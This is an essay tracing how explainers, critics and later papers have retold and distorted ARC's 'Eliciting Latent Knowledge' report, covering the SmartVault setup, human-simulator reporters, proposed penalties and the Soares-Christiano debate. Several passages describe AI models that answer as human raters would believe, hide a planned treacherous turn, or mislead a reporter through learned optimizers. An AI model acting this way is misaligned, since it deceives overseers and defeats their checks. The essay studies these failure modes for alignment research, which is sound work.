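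Hobbhahn's account of the penalty on computation time contains a more serious reversal. In the report, an encrypted message is a reason for optimism, because recovering the original text would take a prohibitive amount of computing. A reporter that had to draw every possible inference within the human model would face an impossible task, and the penalty would count heavily against it. Christiano and colleagues then object that the training questions may not require any inference this hard, or that such questions might be too hard for both reporters. To make the penalty work, engineers would need to add hard questions on which direct translation saves time.

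Hobbhahn presents the encrypted message as a case where the honest reporter has so much to do that simulating a human takes less computation. Someone who designed a training set from his summary would leave out the difficult questions that the report proposes to include. The mistake is understandable, since the encryption example appears under the heading "Counterexample", a few sentences before the report explains why it may not help.

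Both writers also shorten the explanation of the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. Alexander explains it with a translator of Chinese whom you suspect of making things up. You play a recording that is secretly in Japanese, Arabic or Klingon, and if the translator handles it just as smoothly, you know the translator is faking. This example is more vivid than the report's comparison with a dictionary, and it shows why a reporter's failure on an unfamiliar predictor would be a good sign.

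The counterexample is a fake who has memorised what Chinese sounds like and talks nonsense when played anything else. Alexander says this trick would do even better "under a complexity penalty", but he has confused two penalties. The memorised description scores well on the penalty for working with many predictors but worse on complexity, because the reporter has to store it. In the report, the trick succeeds only if the predictor is simple to describe, as a world of many atoms obeying a few laws might be. Alexander and Hobbhahn both leave out that condition.

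Both explainers give the impression that memorising always defeats this penalty. Christiano and colleagues say the question "isn't completely settled", partly because a good predictor must also know a lot about how the world is initially arranged, including human psychology. They see "significant promise" in the approach when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical.

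Hobbhahn also writes that the penalties are "not intended as a solution to ontology identification", because they would not make the AI's concepts similar to ours. But ontology identification is the search for a correspondence between human concepts and the AI's, and the direct translator embodies that correspondence, so a penalty that reliably selected the direct translator would solve the problem. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the penalties as approaches to ontology identification, though the passage that introduces them returns to the two reporters and hardly mentions ontology. Hobbhahn's readers might think that even a perfect penalty would leave engineers with the separate task of getting the AI to think in human terms.

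### The passage Hobbhahn doubted

Hobbhahn asked readers three times to tell him about anything wrong or unclear, and he singled out his description of imitative generalization, the search for new beliefs that would help people predict better, saying he wasn't confident he had understood it. His doubt was justified, because he copied the report's three steps with "model" in place of "Bayes net" and then said that the technique proposes changes "for the AI model". In the report, the human's beliefs change, as Hobbhahn correctly says in his next paragraph.

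A reader thanked Hobbhahn for the summary but got stuck at the bullet points and had to read another post about the technique first. The reader asked what kind of changes Hobbhahn meant, which model they applied to, and how anyone could tell whether a change helped people predict. Hobbhahn promised to make the passage clearer, but the post that includes his reply still has the same bullet points and admission of doubt.

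The report answers all three questions, partly in a footnote. The changes are to what people believe, and a change scores well if people who accept it predict the data well and if they found it plausible beforehand. Writing *z* for a possible change, the search looks for the *z* that maximises

log P(z) + log P(data | z),

where both probabilities are the ones people would assign, with help from AI assistants. Suppose people give a new theory about the vault's wiring a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. In base-2 logarithms, that costs it about 10 bits. If accepting the theory raises the probability they give to what actually happened from 50% to 90% in each of 100 clips, it gains 100 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 85 bits. The search would recommend the theory. People can't do this for millions of candidate theories, so a trained model estimates what they would predict after accepting each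 one.

Hobbhahn's explanation failed here because he stayed so close to the report's wording, which compresses the three steps in the same way. He also removed the words "Bayes net", which were the clearest sign of whose beliefs were supposed to change. Alexander avoided the difficulty by leaving the technique out.

### Do other beginners' explainers make the same changes?

An undergraduate wrote *A bite sized introduction to ELK* as a final project for the ML Safety Scholars Program, and warned readers that errors were very possible. It makes several of the same changes, calling the vault AI "dishonest", describing the reporter as "a second AI" that examines it, and leaving out Bayes nets. As in Hobbhahn's version, the bad reporter defeats the operator strategy by simulating the operator.

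Merging the parts also leads this introduction to describe the AI as lying. The student's vault AI predicts whether a plan will let someone steal the diamond, and then may "output that the diamond is safe" when it knows otherwise. This AI can lie because it makes claims about the diamond. The report's predictor outputs only a video, which is accurate if it matches what the camera will show, even if a thief has faked the picture. The student then explains the penalty on downstream variables by supposing that a dishonest AI works out the truth first and "flips" to a lie near the end, whereas in the report the late variables are suspect because the video is among them.

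The student explains the game itself better. Readers have to repair a proposal before uncovering the answer, and the last exercise makes one of the report's more abstract counterexamples easy to picture. A robber puts a painting in front of the camera, stops to tie his shoe, and only then takes the diamond. A reporter trained to finish quickly can stop processing events while he is still tying his shoe, before the theft, because it can already predict what people will believe.

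Karnofsky made the earliest of these mergers at the start of *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He had commented on a draft of the report but still found the merged version convenient for a quick introduction. Later writers may have copied it from him or from one another, so its recurrence doesn't prove that the report misled each of them independently.

A beginner's explainer can also keep the parts separate. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, an entry in a contest for simplified explanations, retells the report as a fable with almost no technical language. King Croesus keeps his gold in a cave guarded by a three-headed dog, and each head has its own job. Delphy draws a map of how the cave will look from above after a given action, Hasky answers the king's questions about what is going on there, and Ely predicts whether the king would approve. Delphy works through the possible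 actions, and the dog chooses the one that Ely expects the king to like best.

This is the report's arrangement of predictor, reporter, model of human ratings and search. The problem arises when a machine pushes a magpie underneath the gold, where a map drawn from above won't show it. Hasky can say either what Delphy has worked out or what the king would guess from the map, which is that the bird has gone outside. The fable begins with mercenaries who might be plotting to steal, then contrasts them with the dog, Cerberus, who only wants cookies, and says "there is no malicious actor here".

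The fable also illustrates the worst-case standard well. Croesus trains Hasky by drawing a ball blindfolded from a jar, where green balls are direct translators and red ones are human simulators. His friend Lydia, who plays the breaker, defeats a training method by showing that its jar contains at least one red ball, without claiming anything about how many there are or how likely he is to draw one. The fable thus presents simulation as a possibility, while Hobbhahn sometimes makes it sound like a forecast by writing that a reporter "has learned" to simulate people.

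The writer still dropped the report's condition about cost, and has Lydia reject the idea of consulting experts because the dog may come to understand more than humanity does. Lydia also objects to a penalty on slow replies. She imagines that Cerberus thinks in smells, so translating hundreds of mingled odours takes longer than guessing what the king would say. Christiano and colleagues consider that objection incomplete, because the predictor has already done much of the work and the translator may be able to reuse it.

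In *The ELK Framing I've Used*, written for readers who already knew the report, a forum user proposed a different division into an optimizer that pursues some goal, a predictor that watches the optimizer and forecasts how it will change the world, and a describer that gives feedback on the result. The user calls this a slightly different problem. One difference is that the optimizer has its own goal and the predictor observes it from outside, whereas the report's planner is a search that runs on the predictor's forecasts. An engineer using this version could ask what the optimizer knows that the predictor doesn't, a question that doesn't arise in the SmartVault.

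## Did the critics answer the report or a simplified version of it?

An objection to a simplified version of ELK may not apply to the report itself, so it matters which version each critic had in mind. LessWrong's list of posts on ELK includes several technical responses from February and March 2022, among them *Implications of automated ontology identification* by Alex Flint and co-authors, two posts by Abram Demski, and *Is ELK enough?* by a user called adamShimi. Hobbhahn's summary came out that June and Alexander's post that July, so neither can have influenced these responses, although Karnofsky's shorter retelling was already available. The titles in David Matolcsi's 2025 series on obstacles in ARC's agenda refer to problems that ARC took up after the report.

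The best-known critic, Nate Soares, did work from a retelling, and he warned his readers about it.

### When an AI's abilities jump

In July 2022 Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed a list of alignment plans and explained why he thought most of them avoided the hardest part of the problem. He had described that part in an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects AI systems to eventually work well in domains far beyond their training and to be able to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that a system's abilities will carry over to the new domains but its good behaviour will not.

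Soares compares this with human history. Natural selection worked on genes, but much of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks, which are not encoded in genes. If an AI likewise gains most of its later abilities through something other than gradient descent, the reporter might stop understanding it. Soares imagines researchers who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They learn to decode the visual cortex and follow each new species well enough, until one invents language and abstract mathematics and they cannot decode its thoughts about topology. If the reporter does keep up with the AI, people would have a second system able to understand an alien mind, and would need some reason to trust that system as well.

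Soares addressed these objections to an "imaginary Ryan", based on Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who was developing Christiano's ideas. He did so because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned that his understanding of the plans he discussed was probably wrong in important ways. In his version, a second AI system watches the first and raises the alarm when it starts to contemplate deception. A third, adversarial system uses this knowledge to expose the bad behaviour, so that gradient descent can remove it. The report has no such adversary. Its reporter is a head on the predictor's own network, and raters ask it about the diamond.

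These differences weaken only part of the argument. Soares also worries that gradient descent may be too slow or indirect to correct an AI that has changed in this way. That worry applies to Greenblatt's plan but not to the report, which has raters mark down plans that lose the diamond and doesn't propose correcting the predictor. The rest of the argument still applies, because a head can stop reading a changing predictor correctly as easily as a separate system can.

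### What the report had already conceded

Christiano and colleagues had described a smaller version of the same difficulty in the appendix on learned optimizers, which they told most readers to skip. Suppose the predictor identifies the objects in the room and then, to save time, trains a small model to simulate how they interact. That model may have latent knowledge too. The predictor may train a new one for each video, so the reporter has to work out each translation on the spot.

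The authors hope that the reporter would do this by applying whatever method solves ELK. They fear that it would become a "meta-human-simulator", which trains an inner reporter to answer as a person would and then repeats its answers. As with the original pair of reporters, good answers in training don't reveal which one the engineers have. The authors suggest three ways out:

- People could learn to identify the inner learner and apply ELK to it themselves.
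- The reporter could supply a "certificate", meaning evidence that the search behind its answer was a sound one.
- A method that solves the outer problem might carry over to the inner one unchanged, though the authors don't find this particularly plausible for any rule they consider.

A second case is closer to Soares's textbooks. The predictor may have a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or an outside computer, and use it to run algorithms that build up knowledge of their own. Engineers would then have to look for hidden facts in at least two places. At the extreme, the system uses the scratchspace to design a new kind of AI, and Christiano and colleagues leave the alignment of that AI to future people and their AI systems. They also write that the practical measures they recommend would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that contain learned optimization.

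Soares's first objection points to a gap that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" already acknowledges. Anyone who knew ELK only from the SmartVault example would think the gap was an oversight.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Soares at length in the comments. He explained that the aim is to keep the reporter up to date as gradient descent changes the model. ARC usually considers a single step and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. If that is always possible, a reporter that is honest at the start of training will still be honest at the end.

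Such a chain has to be very reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes a million steps and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of turning the direct translator into something else. The translator would then survive training only about 37% of the time. With a one-in-a-billion chance per step, it would survive about 99.9% of the time. Engineers couldn't count on catching the change, because a human simulator also gives the right answer to every question whose answer people can check.

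The chain also has links only for gradient steps, so the reporter would not be updated if the AI filled a notebook with a new theory of physics while its parameters stayed the same. Christiano was aware of this. He said ARC writes down ways an AI's abilities could extend far outside training, such as longer deductions from true premises or continued learning by trial and error in a new environment, and then asks whether an alignment method would extend with them. He thought some sources of new ability posed real problems, but none looked fatal.

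Christiano's main complaint was that Soares hadn't described what the AI would be computing after the turn, so nobody could check whether a reporter would fail to follow it. He also disagreed with picturing the reporter as another AI trying to decode the predictor from outside. A reporter built as a head that shares the predictor's computation can use results it could never have reached by itself, which answers much of the objection that the reporter must be as capable as the AI.

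That comparison fails in one case the report describes. In the appendix on related work, Christiano and colleagues write that the worst cases for ELK are those where matching a human concept to the predictor is more complex than the predictor. In those cases, the reporter could not be a small addition to the predictor. It might still be harmless, since even an enormous dictionary does not plan. Soares's objection holds if finding the right translation takes the same open-ended problem-solving that makes the predictor hard to trust. That might happen when the reporter has to interpret a newly trained inner model.

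John Wentworth, who wrote about the pointers problem, objected to Christiano's demand for concrete cases. In a summary he called uncharitable, he said ARC was assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, researchers who work only on problems they can already state will miss it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he didn't mean "formal". He said he might accept the sharp left turn as the pattern behind many failures if some proposals had survived every ordinary objection and then failed because of it, but existing proposals all fail for simpler reasons. Wentworth also thought that working from concrete failures would overlook unknown dangers. Christiano admitted his comparison was unfair, but he likened this objection to telling cryptographers not to bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security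 is hard.

Christiano is right that Soares described no case that a breaker could use, but Wentworth's point still limits what the game can establish. Christiano and colleagues say they want a strategy for which they can't think of any counterexample despite trying hard. Such a strategy may still have one, and the phrase "worst case" makes it easy to confuse with a strategy that has none.

The two sides also disagreed less about the odds of success than the argument suggests. That April, Xu had put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about one in three, so at least one of the report's authors also expected the problem to remain unsolved.

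### A second attempt at the same disagreement

In September 2022 Soares published another account, written after several rounds of argument with Greenblatt. It describes the plan in two parts. The first is a thought experiment in which engineers have a perfect measure of good behaviour, and a devil who can find the inputs on which the AI does worst by that measure. Training on those inputs would remove the bad behaviour. In the second part, ELK replaces both the measure and the devil, on the reasoning that engineers can stop any misbehaviour as soon as the AI itself has some knowledge of it.

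Soares doubted that any adversary could keep an advanced AI from telling training from real use. He also suggested that both sides might accept a conditional claim, for instance that this family of plans offers little hope if early systems can gain significant abilities outside their training by methods other than more gradient descent. As Soares understood it, Greenblatt tentatively agreed with this claim and Christiano did not.

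An argument that persuaded Greenblatt may therefore not refute Christiano's position. In the report, Christiano and colleagues have a different main use for ELK, which is to build a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. They admit that even if their larger plan worked perfectly, the last step could still produce an AI that behaves well in training and catastrophically in use. They hope the same techniques will help with that problem, because it too requires training to prefer an honest system over another that scores equally well. Soares's September objections are mostly to this hope, which the report doesn't develop into a method.

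### Ranking proposals or rejecting them

In a review, Akash objected to the worst-case standard, which the report does apply. Akash argued that alignment researchers want to reduce the chance of catastrophe as far as possible, so it seemed more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce it. The builder-breaker game doesn't produce such a ranking, because a method that fails one time in a hundred gets the same verdict as one that nearly always fails.

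Made-up figures for two methods show where the disagreement lies.

| Chance of an honest reporter (invented) | Next model | Model 100 times larger | Model 10,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Method B | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Both methods fail under the rules of the game, but Akash would still choose one, depending on how long people need it to work. A is the better choice if the next model could help people reach a safe position, and B is better if developers will build much larger models whatever happens.

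Christiano and colleagues discuss optimists who expect ELK to become a problem only with superintelligent systems, and who hope that weaker systems, trained with methods such as debate, will help people solve alignment before then. Christiano and colleagues would like a method that works even if that hope fails, and call this ARC's "plan A".

They are also strict because aiming for a win greatly narrows the search for ideas, if the game can be won at all. A ranking would keep many partial solutions under consideration. This is compatible with Akash's view, because researchers can use one standard to search for ideas and another to decide which ones to use.

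"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes roughly that in its emergency plan, where no single method has to survive the worst case. The plan is to train many reporters with different penalties, collect labels from people likely to make different mistakes, and add a small amount of extremely careful data. It would also withhold some of the data from the predictor, so that the predictor couldn't be sure what the human evaluators were capable of. Given more time, the plan would include testing each method by training it on weaker data and trying it against evaluators who had played no part in the training.

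Akash wanted to know what ARC would do if very capable AI were two years away and ELK remained unsolved, and the emergency plan answers much of that question. But ARC doesn't estimate how much any one penalty helps or describe what would persuade it to stop working on the worst case.

Christiano came close to Akash's position in a forum comment. He expected ARC's research to help in practice, mostly by suggesting algorithms and difficulties, even if the worst-case problem turned out to be impossible. These would be one input into a "much messier process" of working out what will happen. Akash's objection is therefore strong against anyone who treats a counterexample as a reason not to use a method, but weaker against the authors, who would use several methods that had failed in their own game.

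Akash also complained that the report lacked context, and that people kept asking whether ELK was the whole of alignment. The report does answer that question. Christiano and colleagues call ELK a narrow slice of the problem and list what they leave out, including the complexity of human values, the meaning of "agency", and the definition of honesty. Akash also heard people ask how anyone could get a superintelligent predictor that hadn't already overpowered humanity. The report gives no clear answer to this, and they mostly take the predictor as given.

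### Can any check hold a clever enough AI?

The forum post *ELK shaving* is named after "yak shaving", an endless series of small tasks that somebody has to finish before the real one. *ELK shaving* turns a question about the video into a question about truthfulness. It also objects more broadly that no clever constraint will stop a sufficiently smart AI, because such an AI can do whatever it likes.

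That objection would be decisive if ELK were meant to contain an AI that had already escaped and wanted to stay free. In the SmartVault, people check each plan before the vault carries it out. If the search finds 1,000 plans and 20 of them lose the diamond while a convincing video hides the loss, an honest reporter lets people give those 20 low ratings. A brute-force search doesn't favor the bad plans or try to get them past the people checking.

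The objection is stronger if the trained predictor contains an agent with its own aims. The reporter depends on the predictor's internal computation, and the agent might arrange that computation to mislead it. Christiano's interest in ontology identification began with a similar case, in which gradient descent produces a "competent consequentialist", a system that chooses actions for their results. The report discusses most of this in its appendix on learned optimizers. *ELK shaving* thus comes close to the gap that Soares found, but gives much less argument for it.

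Soares also replaces the report's question with a broader one. If the reporter keeps pace with the AI, he writes, the plan is basically back to making an AI truthful. He considers truth a much harder target than diamonds because a diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas "truth" depends on what the operators believe, which translations of an alien concept count as manipulation, and what an honest speaker may leave out.

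Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by asking only narrow questions, but this doesn't remove a more basic worry that Soares has. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen target after its abilities jump, even one as simple as making diamonds. The same worry applies when the target is answering correctly where a diamond is.

### What the planner might know

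The argument in *Is ELK enough?* depends on a distinction that Hobbhahn and Alexander both left out. Its author explained in the comments that the idea came from treating the predictor and the planner as separate. The planner might prepare a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is ready to stop, while the predictor knows nothing about it. The predictor could work this out if it needed to, but forecasting a few minutes of video may not require it. A reporter attached to the predictor would then have no knowledge of the planned turn to report.

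This can't happen with a brute-force search, which has no intentions to hide. A realistic planner would use learned models to choose which plans to consider, and those models might contain knowledge the predictor lacks. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would care about ELK for each of these models, but that this complication doesn't change the basic picture.

One commenter suggested a design that would put this into practice. Most of the computation would happen in shared layers, with small heads for predicting, planning and reporting. The reporter could then use nearly everything the planner uses, and engineers could feed it the planner's activations to be sure. *Is ELK enough?* shows, in its author's later view, how hard ELK is for people who have no access to the planner.

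That condition is a useful addition to the problem, and the report's main text doesn't state it. Someone who knew only the versions that merge the planner and the predictor would have had trouble finding it, because without a separate planner, there is nothing to withhold from the predictor.

### An old problem with a new name?

Another possible objection is that ELK is just ontology identification renamed. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged the connection even in its very short announcement, which called the core difficulty "closely related to ontology identification" and to other similar statements of the problem. Whether the report added anything is a separate question, and one way to answer it is to look at what happens when the report applies its method to an older proposal.

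The first write-up of ontology identification that Christiano and colleagues know of, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, suggests a solution based on bisimulation, which roughly means matching the states of two models so that matched states look alike and lead to states that also match. Suppose the AI's model has one state in which the diamond is on its pedestal and another in which the diamond is gone and a photo covers the lens. In both, the camera shows a diamond now and a minute from now. The same is true of the state "diamond safe" in people's model, so matching both of the AI's states to it satisfies these conditions perfectly.

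The correct match for the second state would be "diamond stolen, photo over the lens", and it may do worse. If people believe a taped photo usually slips within the hour, but this thief has fixed his so that it never will, the correct match predicts changes that don't occur. Bisimulation favors the same mistake a human simulator makes. Christiano and colleagues add that this probably wouldn't surprise the people who made the proposal, who never claimed it would work in the worst case.

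The counterexample gives a specific reason why an existing idea fails, which renaming the problem would not have produced, although it is short and someone could have found it without the name "ELK". The report also distinguishes between problems that might be confused under a single label. "Model splintering", for example, concerns carrying goals from one model to another when part of the translation is already available. Christiano and colleagues point out that this partial translation would be enough to answer their narrow questions, so research on model splintering starts from what they are trying to obtain.

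The charge is stronger against the report's proposed solutions than its careful credits might suggest. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested ways to encourage a model to represent events themselves rather than people's judgements of them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that his discussion hints at some of the ideas behind their penalties, though they describe it as even more informal and preliminary than their own.

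## What do reference pages and recent papers now say the problem is?

A newcomer to ELK in 2025 or 2026 can look it up on a question-and-answer site, a forum tag page, a bibliography or an online guide to AI. These pages may be all they read, though they are not an authority on what the report argues.

Some reference pages repeat ARC's own description of the problem. Much of *What is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?* on AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, is a quotation of ARC's short problem statement. The statement covers the forecasts, the planning and the tampering, and ends with the question of how to train the model to report what it "knows" about events off screen. LessWrong's tag page for ELK, last edited in January 2025, has the same quotation. Both pages also open by calling ELK "an open problem in AI safety", so one may have borrowed from the other.

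The quotation keeps the predictor separate from the planner, whereas Hobbhahn and Alexander had merged the two. But it ends before the reporter and the human simulator come up, so readers learn what ARC wants but not why training on labelled examples might fail to produce it. For more detail, AISafety.info links to a summary of the report and the contest, which may be Hobbhahn's post.

### An incentive in the wrong place

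Another AISafety.info answer, *How is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?*, does try to explain why training might fail. It describes the predictor as "an AI agent" that predicts the state of the world and then acts, and the reporter as "another model". According to this answer, the key challenge is that training the reporter on human labels "incentivizes the predictor" to model what the human trainer would believe.

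In the report, the labels create that incentive for the reporter, so freezing the predictor's parameters while training the reporter doesn't solve the problem. The reporter can still become a human simulator even if the predictor is perfectly good. Freezing would work if the labels were instead corrupting the predictor.

AISafety.info also explains the incentive by saying that human labellers are sometimes mistaken. But the two reporters score equally well in training even when every label is correct, so this explanation might mislead readers into thinking that careful labelling would be enough.

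According to the answer, Christiano's plan "seems to be" to build a minimal AI that can help with safety research. The reporter would find misaligned thoughts in the predictor, and engineers would train those thoughts away in small steps. This is closer to the plan that Soares attributed to Greenblatt than to the SmartVault, where raters reject bad plans and nobody corrects the predictor. The phrase "seems to be" suggests that the writer was piecing the plan together from outside. The answer cites no source for its account of ELK, so readers can't trace its mistakes to an earlier explainer.

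A third answer, AISafety.info's *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, calls ELK a "research agenda" for getting an AI to communicate honestly what it knows but doesn't state by default. It explains ontology identification well. In the report's main examples, the predictor thinks in finer detail than people do, but the page adds that an AI might also use higher-level abstractions than people, who would then have no word for what it has noticed.

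### One AI with something to hide

The *You On AI Field Guide* has more than 8,500 entries. Its page on ELK names no author and doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it. The page credits the problem to Christiano and Xu and leaves out Cotra, even in the list of further reading.

In the guide's version of the vault, a thief has already taken the diamond and replaced the camera feed with a recording. A single AI protects the vault, knows about the theft and must answer when someone asks whether the diamond is there. It "faces two indistinguishable strategies", reporting the truth or reporting what a person looking at the sensors would conclude. The guide correctly says that both strategies satisfy the training signal wherever people can check, and that the second may be easier to learn. On this point the guide is more accurate than AISafety.info's account of ARC's methods.

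But the guide puts the choice at the wrong time. In the report, training determines which reporter the engineers have before anyone asks about a theft, and a human simulator never weighs the truth against a more welcome answer. The guide also places the question after the theft, while the report's raters ask about a plan that the vault has not yet carried out, so an honest "no" can still save the diamond.

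The guide treats the AI as choosing what to say, so it describes each counterexample as a way for a capable system to evade the requirement to be honest. It compares the report to a map of a maze in which every promising corridor turned out to be a dead end. The comparison leaves out the ideas in the appendix that had no clear counterexample yet, and Christiano's estimate of even odds for a worst-case solution. The guide also says the report's authors called their own rigour "almost obsessive", but doesn't say where they used the phrase.

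The guide also stretches the problem by treating fluent, confident and false text as a version of ELK. This fits when a model has computed the right answer but outputs a popular error instead. But if a chatbot invents a court case because it has no knowledge of a real one, there is no hidden answer to elicit, and even a perfect direct translator could only report that the model lacks this knowledge.

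The reference site Longterm Wiki presents ELK as the problem of detecting strategic deception, in which a system misleads people to advance a goal. A human simulator needs no such goal, and would say "the diamond is safe" even if no human or machine gained anything from the mistake.

These pages and the 2022 explainers all give the AI more agency than the report does, but their wording and details differ. AISafety.info describes a predictor that acts, the *You On AI* guide describes a guard that chooses its answer, and Longterm Wiki describes a deceiver. If one had copied another, they would probably share some phrases or examples. It is more likely that each simplified the report independently, because a story about one AI that knows something and won't say it is easier to tell than one about a predictor, a planner and a reporter.

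### A machine summary of a summary

One error can be traced through its sources. The Stafforini bibliography, an online catalogue, lists Hobbhahn's summary of the report with an abstract marked "AI-generated". The abstract, which is at least two steps removed from the report, begins by wrongly defining ELK as "methods that distill or summarize representations of language models or other systems".

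Neither the report nor Hobbhahn defines it that way. The definition most likely comes from the title of Hobbhahn's post, which ends in "Distillation/summary". On the forums, a distillation is a shorter explanation of someone else's work. The abstract applied this description of the post to the post's subject.

The description of the penalty on "downstream" variables, those the predictor computes late, changed gradually over the same steps. Hobbhahn kept the penalty but muddled the word "downstream". The machine-written abstract omits the word and describes "penalizing reporters for responses that depend too much on variables in the predictor".

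Without that word, the penalty favors the wrong reporter. Suppose the direct translator reads 20 of the predictor's variables, none of them computed late. The human simulator reads only three: the actions and the two parts of the video, the second of which is computed late.

| What engineers penalise (invented numbers) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late variables (the report) | 0 | 1 | Translator |
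| Any variable in the predictor (the abstract) | 20 | 3 | Simulator |

A direct translator has to depend on the predictor's variables, because they contain the knowledge it translates. Hobbhahn's confusion over "downstream" may have made the word easier to drop, but he never suggested penalising every variable, so the machine introduced the final mistake. None of the other reference pages repeats it.

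The abstract also says that ELK "has been proposed as a solution", although ELK is the name of the problem. A similar change in meaning appears in research papers, but for a different reason.

### From a problem to a method

EleutherAI's project page starts by saying that people have no surefire way to understand the beliefs of the models they train, so if a model knows something they don't, they can't be sure of recovering it. The 2021 report is about the same gap in knowledge. The page leaves out the report's planner and its two reporters that do equally well in training, and instead uses examples of language models that repeat human falsehoods or become less truthful after training on human ratings.

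Unlike the report's predictor, a language model already answers questions. The problem for EleutherAI is that people can't rely on those answers. Its project builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and to its negation add up to roughly one.

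A probe attached to a language model is quite similar to the report's extra head, and it could fail in the same way. If viewers of a faked video are 95% sure that the diamond is safe, they are 5% sure that it isn't. These add up to 100%, so a probe that had learned to track the viewers' opinion would also pass the consistency test.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) defines ELK by the kind of solution it studies. It calls ELK an "approach", credits it to the 2021 report, and says the aim is to find patterns in a network's activations that "robustly track the true state of the world", even when people can't trust or easily verify the model's output.

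The report asks for any training strategy that works, and reading activations is only one possible approach. Mallen and colleagues define the problem more narrowly because they were running experiments on one family of methods. Someone who learned the term from their paper might think that a solution has to search for patterns in activations. But they keep the central difficulty, which they describe as finding patterns that still hold for questions whose answers people can't verify. The machine-written abstract seems to have misread a title.

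### Beliefs or the truth?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI which "honestly reports its beliefs". It quotes the 2021 report's description of the aim, which is to get an AI to report what it knows regardless of how learning has shaped its mind.

The two papers would give different answers when the model itself is mistaken.

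| Situation | What the model believes | What a viewer believes | Honest report of belief | Pattern that tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theft fools the viewer only | Gone | Safe | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A theft fools the model as well | Safe | Safe | "Safe" | "Gone" |
| The model suspects a theft that never happened | Gone | Safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Friedl and colleagues want an honest answer in all three situations, even though that answer is false in two of them. A pattern that tracked the true state of the world perfectly would be right every time, but engineers can't extract a fact that the model has wrong and doesn't represent anywhere. The report avoids most of this difficulty because its goal is to elicit what the model "knows", and a counterexample in its game counts only if the model knows that the reporter's answer is wrong. Only the first situation meets that condition,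 and the two definitions agree there.

Friedl and colleagues also found the problem's name ambiguous, because the report never specifies who the knowledge is latent for. They call a fact latent if the person asking about it can't observe it directly. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The operator sees every point in the scan but can't interpret it, so the size of an object ahead is latent for the operator. The size is also latent for the drone, which has to infer it but may do so much better than the operator.

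AISafety.info uses "latent" for knowledge that the AI has but doesn't state by default. The two meanings differ in easy cases. For example, if you can see that it is raining and the AI knows this but hasn't mentioned it, its knowledge is latent in AISafety.info's sense. The rain is not latent in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and anyone could check the AI's answer by looking out of the window.

Their formal definition describes the world as a network of causally linked variables. The engineers may use any training data and objective that depend only on variables they can observe. The resulting AI must be able to answer questions about the variables, adapt its behaviour optimally when conditions change, and be honest. They call this AI an "agent", but they usually discuss its decision about which answer to give, so the word is less misleading here than in AISafety.info's account of the predictor.

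For a system that also performs tasks, they suggest a combined score, such as the lower of its task score and its question-answering score. An AI that scored 0.9 on the task and 0.4 on its answers would get 0.4, so it couldn't make up for bad answers by doing the task well.

The definition also gives every variable a unique name, which questions use to refer to it. This makes the problem precise but removes much of what the report calls ontology identification. A predictor that models only atoms may have no variable called "diamond", and the engineers' hardest task might be finding which pattern of atoms the question refers to.

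Their main theorem matches the report's case of perfect labels. No training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if all the feedback during training is correct, because an AI that simulates the people judging its answers could behave in exactly the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out the report's penalties on complexity and computation time, since these are meant to separate reporters that give the same answers.

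A 2026 paper on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog mentions ELK more briefly, as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, and contrasts it with problems that have public benchmarks.

All three papers cite the report rather than an explainer as their source for ELK. Citations alone are weak evidence that someone read the report, but Friedl and colleagues also quote it and point out a distinction missing from it, which would be hard to notice from a summary.

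### Did the retellings keep up with ARC?

The 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022. In November 2022, Christiano described a new approach, developed with Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He warned that the post was informal and not "intended to be understandable to many people", which may help explain why general guides rarely mention it.

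The approach starts with examples in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. Engineers look for a mechanistic explanation of why the model keeps predicting pictures of an unchanged diamond, based on the model's parameters and its usual inputs. In a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the engineers get a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture looks the same, but it no longer comes from one stable arrangement of atoms. The system flags the plan because the diamond appears on camera for an abnormal reason.

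Christiano thought this could work even if the robber left a copy that was perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Here somebody engineered a huge disturbance so that it would leave the arrangement unchanged.

This approach does not need a reporter that answers questions in ordinary language. Engineers get a warning instead, but they might also get one when a jeweller takes the diamond out, cleans it and puts it back. The approach develops the idea that the 2021 report described as most exciting, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other.

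By the end of 2022, ARC had a new approach but no solution. Christiano wrote that ARC didn't yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". About a third of its research went into defining that notion, and another third into using explanations to detect anomalies. Finding the explanations came last, and he thought there was a good chance it would prove impossible.

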